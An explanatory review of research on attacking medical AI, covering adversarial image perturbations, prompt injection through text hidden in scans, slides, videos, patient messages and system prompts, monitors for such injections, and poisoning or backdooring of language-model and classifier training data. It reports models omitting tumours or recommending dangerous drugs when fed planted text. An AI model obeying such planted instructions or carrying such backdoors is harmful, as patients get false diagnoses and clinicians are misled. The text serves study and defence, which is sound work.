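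According to the linear explanation, transfer happens because models trained for the same task end up with similar weights. The degree of similarity depends on each network's design and training data. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2020) points out that every earlier black-box study of medical images had trained the substitute and the target on equivalent data. That assumption is realistic for a product trained on a public collection of scans, but much less so for one trained on a hospital's private archive.

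### Early experiments on medical images

Finlayson and colleagues made this assumption in their 2018 experiments. They built one classifier to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, another to detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and a third to detect melanoma in close-up photographs of skin. For each, they took ResNet-50, a standard network already trained on everyday photographs, and trained it further on public medical images.

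They used projected gradient descent with 20 steps and ε set to 0.02. For the black-box tests, they calculated the changes on a separately trained network of the same design. They also tested a visible patch, which an attacker calculates once and can then place on any image. As a control, they used patches cut from real images that the classifier had assigned to the target category with high confidence. The table gives the share of images that the classifiers got right.

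| | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Small changes, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Small changes, black-box | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Calculated patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Calculated patch, black-box | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Patch from a real image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

Every attack was designed to produce the wrong answer, so an accuracy of 0% means the classifiers labelled every diseased image healthy and every healthy one diseased. The black-box accuracies don't show how the remaining errors divided between misses and false alarms. The control patches lowered accuracy far less than the calculated ones, so covering part of the image explains little of the effect.

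The classifiers also gave their wrong answers with high confidence. Their average confidence was 100% on the images with small white-box changes, compared with 90 to 96% on unaltered ones. A rule that sends low-confidence cases to a doctor would have missed the altered images.

The patch is more practical for an attacker, who could place it in front of the lens. The image would then be corrupt before the camera created the file, and a hash stored at that moment would still match. The small changes require access to the digital image, so a hash made at capture could expose them.

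Finlayson and colleagues attacked only their own classifiers, which they modelled on leading published systems, and no deployed product. They describe the small changes as imperceptible to humans but do not report testing this with doctors.

### Are medical images easier to attack?

In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) ran white-box attacks on the same three tasks, again using classifiers they had trained themselves from ResNet-50. With ε at 1/255, which allows each pixel value to change by at most one level on a 256-level scale, multi-step attacks brought accuracy below 1% on all three tasks. The single-step fast gradient sign method left accuracy at 30% on the skin images. They write that attacks on everyday photographs often need an ε above 8/255.

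One of their explanations is that medical images are full of biological texture, so the classifier responds to a large part of the image, including areas irrelevant to the diagnosis. They concede that this is only part of the answer, because many everyday photographs also have complex textures. They consider the size of the networks more important. ResNet-50 was designed to sort photographs into a wide range of everyday categories, and deciding whether a lung has collapsed is a much simpler task. They argue that a network with so much spare capacity becomes very sensitive to small changes to each image. In the linear example, both explanations correspond to a larger sum of absolute weights.

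The comparison with everyday photographs involves two different tasks for the attacker. A medical classifier with two possible answers has only one wrong answer, so the attacker only has to push the image across the threshold. The figure of 8/255 comes from an earlier paper on targeted attacks, in which the attacker has to reach one chosen category out of many. Ma and colleagues' results suggest that this difference matters. When they gave the chest X-ray classifier four possible answers instead of two, and counted any wrong answer as a success, the attacks generally did more damage. At an ε of 0.3/255, for example, accuracy under the single-step attack fell from 16% with two answers to 3% with four. By that logic, everyday photographs should also be easy to attack if any wrong category will do.

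In a fairer comparison, they altered some example images of both kinds by the same range of amounts and plotted how quickly the classifier's error grew. It grew steeply for the medical images and slowly for the everyday photographs. This supports the explanation based on network size, although a few plotted examples can't show how general the pattern is.

Their chest X-ray classifier also looks weak even before the attack. It was right on 94% of unaltered images, but given one diseased and one healthy image, it would have scored the diseased one higher only about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Both results are possible if most of the images are healthy and the classifier calls nearly everything healthy. If the published figures are right, the classifier had little ability to detect disease that the attack could destroy.

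It is well established that medical image classifiers are easy to attack when the attacker has white-box access, but it is much less certain that they are easier to attack than other image classifiers. Ma and colleagues report that the altered medical images were easy to detect, at least when the attacker had not tried to fool the detector.

### A questionnaire with medical rules

Survey answers resemble a table of laboratory results more than images do. In *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems*, Liu (2025) attacked a copy of a published research system that asks a person up to eight questions and then predicts whether their risk of dying within four years is high or low. Liu trained the copy on 122,019 records from a US health survey and kept another 60,611 for testing. The copy used 50 inputs, such as age, body mass index, smoking history and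 difficulty walking. The attacker had white-box access, and Liu did not test a deployed product.

Liu tried six attack methods on 1,000 people whom the system had classified correctly. The weakest method reversed 33% of the predictions and the strongest 65%, averaged over seven values of ε, the maximum change allowed to each input. These averages are hard to interpret because the inputs ran from −1 to 1 and the largest ε was 2.0, which would let an attacker change any input to any other value in that range. Liu acknowledges that staff could easily spot a 20-year-old whose age is recorded as 60.

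On the scales that Liu gives, the smallest limit, 0.1, allows a person's age to change by about three years and their body mass index by 1.5 units. Within that limit, the methods reversed between 18% and 37% of predictions. Some of the people affected were probably already close to the threshold, where the linear example suggests that a small edit is enough.

To keep the altered records believable, Liu wrote 247 rules and used a program to correct any values that broke them. One rule allows pregnancy only in women aged 15 to 50. Liu reports a 97.6% success rate in producing clinically plausible records. This is the share of combinations of method and ε that passed an initial check (41 of 42), not the share of patients or records.

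There are other reasons to doubt that the records were realistic. Several of the rules Liu describes concern blood glucose or blood pressure, neither of which is among the 50 inputs. Many of the inputs are answers to yes-or-no questions, and if "no" is −1 and "yes" is 1, then lowering a "yes" to 0.9 produces an answer no one could give. The published algorithms include no explicit step that rounds such values to "yes" or "no". If the attack had to choose between the two, it might achieve much less when limited to small changes.

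Most of the reversals probably made low-risk people look high-risk. Only 4.5% of the people in the survey data died within four years, so if the 1,000 test cases were a random selection of correct predictions, at most about 50 were people whom the system had rightly called high-risk. Even the lowest success rate, 18%, amounts to about 180 reversals. The published results do not show how often an attack made a high-risk person look safe.

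White-box attacks by Finlayson and colleagues succeeded on every image with only small changes, which suggests that image classifiers are more vulnerable than models using tabular data. This is expected, because small changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in the classifier's output. Liu concludes the opposite, based on success rates of 15 to 25% for image attacks that the paper attributes to Finlayson and colleagues.

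### Transfer to commercial models

A black-box attack from April 2026 is closer to what an outsider could do. In *When Background Matters*, Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026) tested an attack called MedFocusLeak on vision-language models, which take an image and a question and write an answer. They calculated the changes using freely available image models as substitutes, then submitted the altered images to six other models: two specialised medical models from research groups, two general models that anyone can download, and two commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both companies have since released newer models.

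The attack changes only the background of the image, in a way meant to draw the model's attention there, and leaves the part that shows the disease untouched. The changes were limited to 16/255, 16 times the limit that was enough for Ma and colleagues' white-box attacks. When the researchers lowered the limit to 4/255, the attack became much weaker, which fits the idea that a transfer attack needs larger changes to make up for an imperfect substitute model.

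The test used 1,000 images, including X-rays, CT and MRI scans, mammograms and ultrasound. Another language model compared each tested model's findings for the original and altered images and gave a score from 0 to 1. A high score meant that an important diagnostic detail had changed while the report still described the same kind of examination. The two downloadable general models averaged 0.79 and 0.75. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly scored between 0.4 and 0.5, as did one of the medical models.

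The score of 0.48 is an average rating, not the share of attempts that fooled the model. The judging instructions reserve scores from 0.4 to 0.6 for ambiguous or very minor changes, so the average could come from many trivial changes or from a mixture of serious errors and failed attacks. The judge did not score every alteration highly, since an earlier attack scored only about 0.08 against GPT-5. The results do not show how many diseased patients the models reported as healthy, but Ghosh and colleagues give an example in which a model described a brain scan with a possible tumour as completely normal. In another, the change went the opposite way, from a possible mole-like growth to a suspected melanoma.

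Three medical interns rated the quality of the altered images at an average of 3.5 out of 5, where 3 means noticeable changes and 5 means no visible difference. That score is hard to reconcile with the researchers' description of the changes as imperceptible. In the detailed ultrasound results, the headings for GPT-5 and one medical model also include the word "predicted". If the numbers under those headings are estimates, they are not evidence that the attack worked.

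Ghosh and colleagues altered the images without access to the internals of GPT-5 or Gemini, and the changes affected both models' answers. They didn't test any of the six models as a diagnostic product in a hospital, but a company that builds a medical product on a commercial model can't assume that keeping the model's weights secret will protect the product.

### An attack that mostly caused false alarms

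In May 2026, Gabriel and Yusuf published *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI*, which includes an audit of a chest X-ray classifier they had trained themselves. The classifier, based on the standard DenseNet121 network, sorted images into COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal. They attacked this classifier, not a deployed product, using white-box access and a single gradient step. The experiment was small, with 600 training images and 150 test images (50 per class).

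At the smallest limit they tried, 0.021, accuracy fell from 89.3% to 62.0% (61.3% in a second table, a difference of one image). The drop is clear even with so few images, but most of the added errors were false alarms or confusion between the two diseases. The classifier wrongly flagged 11 of the 50 normal images before the attack and 29 after it, 24 of them as pneumonia. After the attack, it also misclassified 14 COVID-19 images, 13 as pneumonia and one as normal, and 15 of the other pneumonia images. Even if it called all 15 normal, it reported at most 16 of the 100 diseased patients as healthy.

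This happened because the attack pushed each image away from the right answer without aiming for a particular wrong one. The image ended up in whichever category was easiest to reach, which for this classifier was often pneumonia. An attacker who wanted a diseased patient to look healthy would aim for "normal" instead. The audit did not measure how well that would work, so the fall in accuracy it found can't be used to estimate how many diseased patients an attacker could pass off as healthy.

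Image compression and differences between scanners can change pixels by about as much as an attack does, and Gabriel and Yusuf suggest that classifiers in everyday use may therefore already be failing in this way. That does not follow, because such changes are not aligned with the gradient. In the linear example, random changes moved the score only a hundredth as far as an attack of the same size. Scanner differences are not purely random and can certainly cause errors, but a gradient-based attack is a poor way to estimate how many.

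Their other experiment gives more direct evidence that a change can cause errors without an attacker. They wrote 20 case descriptions in both standard English and Nigerian Pidgin, keeping the patients and symptoms the same, and asked two language models for a diagnosis. Llama 3.1, a general model, got 16 right in English and 13 in Pidgin. N-ATLAS, a model developed for Nigerian languages, fell from 17 to 11. The size of these drops is uncertain because there were only 20 cases.

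## How can text hidden in an image or a record change a diagnosis?

A sentence in the margin of a scan can make a vision-language model report a visible tumour as healthy tissue. This attack, called prompt injection, uses ordinary words instead of the calculated changes to thousands of pixels used in other attacks. It works because developers train these models to read text and follow instructions.

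### Why a model follows text it should only read

Suppose a hospital program uses a language model to summarise a referral letter. The program joins the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the doctor's request and the letter into one text, and anything in that text can influence the summary. Markers may show where the letter begins, and training can make the model give more weight to the system prompt than to the letter, but this is only a learned tendency. Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) write in *What the model knows but does not say* that such models have no formal way to tell instructions from data. If the letter contains an instruction to leave out a kidney tumour, the summary may leave the tumour out.

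A vision-language model can read words in a picture as well as ordinary text, so instructions hidden in either an image or a written record can affect its output. A blood-count classifier doesn't have this weakness because it reads only numbers from fixed fields, which can't hold written instructions.

An attack through a letter or a scan is called indirect prompt injection. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a review of risks in health systems, distinguishes this from direct prompt injection, in which the user's own prompt changes how the model behaves.

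An attacker who hides text in an image or a record doesn't need the model's weights or a substitute model, because the attack doesn't involve calculating a gradient. The same English sentence can work on any model that processes English.

### Tumours reported as healthy

In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) tested four commercial models on images from 18 patients with conspicuous, confirmed cancers. They used three images each of liver CT, liver MRI, liver ultrasound, melanoma photographs, endoscopy and stained tissue. The researchers asked the models to describe each image, and added text telling them to name the organ but call it healthy. They put this text in the typed request, in the image itself or in an image shown just before it. Text within images was large and high-contrast, low-contrast or tiny.

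The table gives the share of answers that a physician judged to have missed the lesion. An answer did not count as a miss if it contained a refusal to give false information or a statement that the model had ignored the disease as instructed.

| | Without attack | With attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

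The paper reports 594 attacks, although the sample sizes in its right-hand column add up to 509. The attacks are all variations on 18 images. Every image showed cancer, so the test didn't measure how often the models would mistake healthy tissue for cancer. The models also performed poorly before anyone attacked them.

In some of the attacks, the attacker's sentence was in plain view in the typed request. The model couldn't distinguish it from the doctor's own words, so following it was arguably correct. The low-contrast images are closer to a covert attack. GPT-4o and Reka Core missed lesions about as often with low-contrast text as with conspicuous text, but the miss rate fell from 69% to 14% for Claude 3 Opus and from 58% to 33% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Text that is hard for people to see may also be hard for a model to read. Claude 3 Opus's 14% is lower than its miss rate without an attack,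 which shows how much these rates can vary by chance.

Newer models have since replaced all four, but medical studies have been slow to test the newer ones. Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, ran their experiments in February 2026, but on model versions dated between February 2024 and June 2025. Hauke and colleagues also used older models, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3. These results don't show whether models released in 2026 are any safer.

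### False findings on the screen

Zhang and colleagues gave four models short video clips of surgery and colonoscopy. In the attacked clips, a small box in the corner displayed a false result, as if from an automatic detector. The table shows how often the models missed visible bleeding when the box showed a result of no bleeding. Each figure comes from ten clips, which the researchers ran three times.

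| | Without the box | With the box |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 23% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0% | 43% |
| o4-mini-high | 20% | 50% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 0% | 58% |

The box could also cause false alarms. Qwen 2.5-VL was right on 70% of clips without bleeding, but on only 3% when the box contained a false report of bleeding. Across all tasks, which included finding polyps and surgical needles, text in just the first frame lowered o4-mini-high's accuracy from 65% to 44%. A 30-second clip has about 750 frames, so a surgeon might never see such text. When Zhang and colleagues disguised the false result as a readout from surgical equipment, o4-mini-high missed bleeding as often as with the conspicuous box. The two Gemini models missed it in only 7% and 10% of cases.

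The box contains a false finding rather than an instruction. Even a model that separated instructions from data perfectly could get the answer wrong, because it would correctly treat the box as data. A model also should not ignore every such box, since a real detector might display one. To resist this attack, the model has to check the text against the picture and give the picture more weight when they conflict.

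### Pen marks on pathology slides

Misleading text can also get into an image without an attacker. Pathologists often write on glass slides, for example to record a tumour's stage or circle tissue for a later test. Clusmann, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *A pen mark is all you need*, surveyed five German pathology institutions and found pen marks on an average of 18% of slides. Two-thirds of the marked slides had readable text, so a vision-language model would encounter text on roughly one slide in eight.

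The researchers digitally added handwriting beside the tissue on 42 slides. They asked Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o for the stage of a bowel tumour, the number of lymph nodes containing cancer, or the mutation in a thyroid tumour. Without handwriting, the models' average accuracy was 52% for tumour stage, 31% for lymph nodes and 64% for mutations. With a correct handwritten label, overall accuracy was 100% for both Claude models and 84% for GPT-4o. With a false one, it was 0% for all three models, over 126 answers each.

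Logos had nearly the same effect. The researchers invented an ovarian cancer centre and a prostate cancer centre, and put one centre's logo on slides of the other cancer. The models then named the right cancer in 0 to 9% of cases, compared with 18 to 43% without a logo.

The researchers wrote the false labels in these experiments themselves, to imitate accidental mislabelling. They did not measure how often real pen marks are wrong, and they acknowledge that such marks are right more often than not. Accuracy on these tasks also does not measure the rate of missed cancers, since a model that gets the tumour stage wrong has still diagnosed cancer. The lymph-node task comes closest, because a model that copied "0/12" from a label written on the wrong patient's slide would report twelve clean nodes whatever the tissue showed.

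A correct label can also make a model seem more accurate than it is. If a hospital tests a model on slides with the diagnosis handwritten on them, the model may score close to 100% by reading the handwriting, then do far worse on unmarked slides.

The three models were general commercial ones. *Potential weakness of popular AI models*, a notice from EKFZ for Digital Health, one of the institutes behind the study, says that models trained specifically for pathology are presumably less prone to this error, but the study did not test whether they are.

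### Text added by the software around the model

In other experiments, the misleading text came from software between the user and the model. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) reports 216 simulated conversations between patients and three small commercial models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. In half of them, a program inserted hidden text into the patient's message. The text either steered the model towards a treatment or cited invented studies and guidelines to support a dangerous one.

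The model gave the unsafe recommendation in 102 of the 108 altered conversations (94%), compared with 4 of the 108 unaltered ones. Two exchanges later, 75 of the altered conversations still contained it. In 45 of the 102 successful attacks, the recommendation was red ginseng, which has some weak evidence behind it. The others included opioids for a headache and drugs that cause birth defects. All six failed attacks were on Claude 3 Haiku, which refused all three times to recommend thalidomide in pregnancy.

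In October 2025, the researchers tried the thalidomide case on larger models. The attack worked in all five conversations with GPT-5, all five with Gemini 2.5 Pro and four of five with Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Fifteen conversations about one drug show that these models could fail badly, but not how often they would fail in general.

Lee and colleagues propose that the attack could come from a malicious browser extension that alters the message before it leaves the patient's computer. Such an extension could probably also alter the model's reply on the screen, which would be simpler and would work whatever safeguards the model had. Prompt injection has a clearer advantage over other attacks when the attacker controls only a document or an image, as in the tumour experiments.

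Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, put the malicious text in the system prompt. A company that builds a medical assistant on someone else's model writes this prompt, and the assistant's users normally can't see it. The researchers gave GPT-4 and GPT-4o summaries of about 200 real hospital discharge notes. The malicious text reduced the share of patients for whom GPT-4 recommended a COVID-19 vaccine from 100% to 4%, and raised the share for whom it suggested a dangerous drug combination from 0.5% to 81%. For GPT-4o, the shares went from 88% to 6% and from 1% to 61%.

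One medical model, PMC-Llama 13B, was much less affected, suggesting the dangerous combination for 11% of patients after the attack, compared with 86% for the newer Llama 3.3. Yang and colleagues attribute this to PMC-Llama's poor ability to follow any instructions. Models that follow instructions well may therefore be more vulnerable to such attacks.

These models followed instructions in the system prompt, where a developer's instructions belong, so strictly speaking none of them confused data with instructions. Whoever wrote the prompt was at fault, so Yang and colleagues recommend showing users the whole prompt. They also tested attacks that retrain the model on corrupted examples.

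### What tests of the remedies show

The simplest remedy is to warn the model. In the experiment on cancer images, Clusmann and colleagues added a sentence reminding the model to keep to the highest ethical standards. This reduced the share of scenarios in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet reported no disease from 65% to 28%, but it didn't help the other three models. In the pen-mark experiment, they told the models to look only at the tissue and ignore labels and watermarks. With misleading labels, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose only from 2.8% to 6.5%, a difference that could be due to chance, and GPT-4o's stayed at 0%. The researchers suggest that an order to call a tumour healthy may alert a model, whereas an ordinary-looking label does not.

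Asking the models to reason step by step had mixed results. Under attack, Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy on clips with bleeding rose from 42% to 67% when it had to assess colour, flow, source and quantity first, but o4-mini-high's fell from 50% to 37%. The written steps often contained errors, and Zhang and colleagues conclude from this that the attack disrupts how the model perceives the scene. This evidence is weak, because a model already following the false result could have produced steps to match it.

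A second model can check the first one's answer. Clusmann and colleagues tried this on the cancer images by telling a second copy of each model to search for malicious content. According to *Coupled or Independent?* (2026), a study of medical vision systems, the second copy failed to solve the problem for three of the four models. It was reading the same image, including the hidden text. Checking only the answer may work no better. When Yang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to tell tampered answers from normal ones, its accuracy was below 1%. Guessing would do better, so the figure probably counts only tampered answers, nearly all of which GPT-4 accepted as normal.

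Removing the text before the model processes the image deals with both false instructions and false findings. The pen-mark study proposes cropping out the background or masking labels, and Zhang and colleagues propose checking video frames for unexpected text, but neither study tested its proposal. Masking should work well for a note in the white margin of a slide. It is harder when ink covers the tissue, and 45% of the marked slides in the German survey had marked regions of tissue. The masking program also has to find any text that the model can read, however faint. Masking can't be used on a referral letter, because the letter consists of text.

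To defend against text attacks, developers can filter the input or build software that keeps instructions and data apart. Hauke and colleagues cite detection rates of 60 to 80% for input filters and, for changes to the surrounding software, protection of up to 95% against attack patterns that the defenders already know. Developers can also reword the input, which may break up a carefully phrased attack. When Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase the prompts, the attack's average success rate fell by about 33 percentage points on GPT-4o but by only 6 on Llama 3.3.

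Hauke and colleagues used a program to translate a model's internal numbers into sentences, then had another language model look for signs of tampering in either those sentences or the final answer. In one test, 50 discharge letters contained hidden instructions for Gemma 3 to write a reassuring summary that left out the disease. The monitor flagged 49 of the 50 cases when it checked the translated sentences, but only 2 when it checked the answers. It raised one false alarm in 50 unaltered letters.

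The monitor did much worse when the hidden text promoted a drug. In one version of that attack, Gemma 3 recommended the drug in all 50 cases, and the monitor flagged 7 from the internal sentences and none from the answers. With Llama 3.3, the same version produced no more flags than unaltered letters did.

The comparison with the final answer may also overstate the need for the internal monitor. The model that judged the answers wasn't given the original letters, so it couldn't detect that a summary had left out a tumour. A program that compared each summary with its letter might catch many of the same omissions, though hidden text in the letter could cause that program to fail too. Hospitals would also find such a program easier to use, because reading a model's internal numbers requires access that companies selling models don't normally give their customers.

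## What happens when the training data are corrupted?

Someone who corrupts a classifier's training data can make the classifier label contaminated samples as clean without altering any patient's specimen, scan or record. The classifier learns a wrong rule and applies it to every patient the rule fits, until somebody retrains or replaces it.

### Poisoning a simple classifier

Suppose a classifier uses a single contamination reading per sample. During training, it sets its threshold midway between the average reading of samples labelled clean and the average reading of those labelled contaminated. If 100 clean samples all read 0 and 100 contaminated samples all read 10, the threshold is 5.

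In label flipping, an attacker relabels 20 of the contaminated samples as clean. The clean average rises to 200/120, or 1.67, the contaminated average stays at 10, and the threshold moves to 5.83. Contaminated samples that read between 5 and 5.83 now pass as clean. This is a modest effect for falsifying a fifth of the contaminated labels, since the classifier still flags a typical contaminated sample. The shift in this classifier's threshold depends on the share of labels that are false, so with 1,000 samples of each kind, 20 false labels move the threshold only to 5.10, and the attacker needs 200 to reach 5.83.

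Clean-label poisoning can produce the same threshold while leaving every label correct. The attacker raises the readings of 20 contaminated samples from 10 to 18.3, which raises the contaminated average to 11.67 and the midpoint to 5.83. Anyone who rechecks the labels against the specimens will find no errors.

A backdoor needs a trigger in the input. Suppose the classifier also has an input for whether a rare code appears in the sample's record. The attacker adds 20 training samples labelled "clean" that read 10 and carry the code. One rule that fits all 220 examples is to subtract 10 from the reading if the code is present, then flag anything above 5. Samples without the code get the same answers as before, but a contaminated sample that reads 10 and carries the code counts as 0 and passes.

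A test without the rare code would miss this backdoor, and poisoning aimed at a small group of patients can also be hard to detect. In a hypothetical test of 10,000 samples, 500 are contaminated, 20 of those come from children, and the classifier normally catches 80% of contaminated samples in every group. If poisoning makes it miss all 20 from children, the 16 additional misses lower overall sensitivity from 80% to 76.8% and accuracy by only 0.16 percentage points. The laboratory would have to calculate sensitivity for children separately to see that it had fallen to zero. Even that calculation would not reveal the problem if the test samples came from the same corrupted records, because each miss would then count as a correct answer.

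### False medical articles in a language model's training text

Language models first learn from huge collections of text, a stage called pretraining. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on one such collection, The Pile. They found that replacing 0.001% of the training tokens (words or pieces of words) with medical misinformation made a model more likely to produce harmful medical statements.

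Alber and colleagues had another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, write 50,000 articles that contradicted accepted medical practice, for example by playing down the risks of an operation. The articles averaged 600 tokens and cost less than $100 in total. The researchers then trained their own models from scratch, sometimes replacing real text with false articles. In some models with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable weights), false articles made up 0.5% or 1% of the training text. Models with 4 billion parameters trained on 104.7 billion tokens, with a smaller share of false articles.

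The smallest dose with a statistically significant effect was 0.001%, in a 4-billion-parameter model. That is about a million tokens, or 1,750 articles, which would cost under $4 to write at the same rate. The researchers measured harm by having the models continue short openings, such as a medical term followed by "treatment", and reviewing hundreds of the resulting passages by hand.

The researchers put false text directly into the training data, so they did not test how much of it would get past a developer's filters. Their models could only continue a text, whereas a medical assistant goes through further training to answer questions. When they trained one poisoned model further on 16,407 medical questions with answers, its harmful output did not fall significantly.

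According to the paper's supplement, the researchers poisoned their own models and used GPT-4 to help check medical statements. An account from NYU Langone, the researchers' hospital, describes them as injecting misinformation into popular models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, but the supplement does not report this.

The poisoned models did as well as the clean ones on the standard medical benchmarks. These benchmarks are mostly multiple-choice questions on a wide range of subjects, while the poison concerned a limited list of medical terms. One of them, MedQA, has 1,273 test questions. If poisoning turned right answers into wrong ones on ten questions about poisoned topics, the score would fall by 0.8 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Choosing from a list is also a different task from writing a paragraph about a drug's risks. Models this small probably score not far above guessing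 on medical exams, so they would have little accuracy to lose.

In *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle in Health Systems*, Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026) expect realistic cases that require several steps of reasoning to expose a poisoned model more readily. This is plausible, but the test must still include the poisoned topic, because a long case about diabetes will not reveal false claims about a vaccine. Alber and colleagues instead propose checking the model's output against a database of medical facts.

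### Poisoned fine-tuning

After pretraining, developers often fine-tune a model by training it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular job. Yang and colleagues, who used malicious system prompts to change the advice of GPT-4 and GPT-4o, also tried to produce the same bad advice through fine-tuning. They used summaries of 1,000 hospital discharge notes for training and about 200 others for testing. Each training note came with a normal answer and a harmful one that included plausible reasons. The table gives the share of test patients for whom the fine-tuned models recommended a COVID-19 vaccine or a dangerous drug combination.

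| | Vaccine, normal training | Vaccine, poisoned training | Drug combination, normal training | Drug combination, poisoned training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 99.5% | 2.5% | 1.0% | 77.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 20.4% | 0.5% | 60.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 12.9% | 5.5% | 94.5% |
| PMC-Llama 13B | 88.6% | 2.5% | 1.5% | 74.1% |

PMC-Llama's trouble with following instructions, which had largely protected it from the malicious prompts, was no help here, since fine-tuning changes the weights themselves.

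The poisoned models in the table appear to have been trained only on harmful answers. That fits the attacker Yang and colleagues have in mind, who fine-tunes a model and then passes the altered weights to others, but the results are weak evidence of what a technician could do by corrupting a few records. The models also had no hidden trigger and gave bad advice to patients in general, so a hospital that asked them a few questions about vaccines would soon notice the problem.

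Some of the poisoned GPT-4o models scored lower on benchmarks than their clean counterparts, although Yang and colleagues describe the effect on scores as negligible. The model poisoned against vaccines scored 69.9% on MedMCQA, compared with 73.6% for its clean counterpart, and the model poisoned to recommend the drug combination scored 61.2% instead of 67.7% on PubMedQA. Both gaps are more than three times their standard error, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. The model poisoned to order unnecessary tests, however, scored slightly higher than its clean counterpart on all three benchmarks. A hospital would normally have no clean version to compare with, and a score of 69.9% would not look suspicious by itself.

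The poisoned versions of Llama 3.3 tended to have larger weights, but recognising this also requires a clean model for comparison. Rewording the questions before they reached the model cut the attack's average success by 43 percentage points on GPT-4o and 17 on Llama 3.3. Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on reworded questions, as an attacker expecting this defence would. After that, rewording cut success by only 10 points on GPT-4o and did not reduce it on Llama 3.3.

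An attacker with access to a model's weights doesn't need training examples. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, researchers inserted false biomedical facts into a model by editing 1.1% of its weights, while preserving its performance on other biomedical tasks. They tested the method on 1,025 false facts.

### Number or share?

The number of samples an attacker must poison to plant a backdoor in a language model appears to stay nearly constant as the training set grows. Developers used to assume that an attacker would have to poison a fixed percentage, so they took some comfort from the size of their training sets. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by pretraining 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters.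 The larger models trained on proportionally more text. The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest, which had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

The researchers found the same pattern with a second backdoor, which made a partly trained model switch from English to German. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 affected how often this backdoor worked much less than changing the number of poisoned examples did.

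The invented classifier with the rare code suggests why. When the code is absent from an example, its weight is multiplied by zero and does not affect the answer, so training on that example leaves the weight unchanged. Only the poisoned examples change it. If each one lowers the weight by 0.04, 250 of them lower it by 10, which is enough to make a reading of 10 count as 0, whether the training set holds 10,000 clean samples or a million. In a language model, the same weights serve many purposes, so clean text can change them too. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean text did slowly weaken the backdoor.

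This also suggests that the share should matter again if contaminated samples with the code and the correct label were common. They would push the weight back up, and the result would depend on the balance between them and the poisoned ones. Label flipping on the one-number classifier works this way, and Yang and colleagues' attack probably does too. Their clean and harmful examples used the same question about similar patients, with no trigger to tell them apart. The attack's success rose with the poisoned share, and for CT scans and X-rays it levelled off only at about 75%. Yang and colleagues conclude that attacks on complex medical tasks need a higher concentration of poison than attacks on general ones. But they seem to have kept the training set at 1,000 notes, so the number and share of poisoned notes rose together and the experiment can't separate their effects.

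Larger models may also learn more from each poisoned example. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* reports that, among 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones were significantly more susceptible. Yang and colleagues found the 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 similarly susceptible, so neither study suggests that size protects a model.

One person could write 250 documents, and the UK AI Security Institute, which took part in the experiments, points out that almost anyone can put text on the public internet. Getting that text into a training set is harder. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, although Alber and colleagues had classed Wikipedia as one of The Pile's more stable parts because volunteers monitor it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*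 (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) shows that attackers can also get text into training data through public discussion pages, on a much larger scale.

It is less clear whether the backdoors would last. Souly and colleagues did not test whether theirs survive the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and they call earlier findings inconclusive. Goh and colleagues cite research from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, in which backdoors survived three common kinds of safety training, but Souly and colleagues note that those researchers had not inserted the backdoors during pretraining. Making a model call one kind of tumour benign is also much more complex than making it write gibberish, and might take more examples.

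### From language models to diagnostic classifiers

Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, apply the poison-count argument to medicine in general. They ran no attacks themselves but, drawing on 41 security studies, state that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a health care AI system whatever the size of its training set, typically with a success rate of at least 60%.

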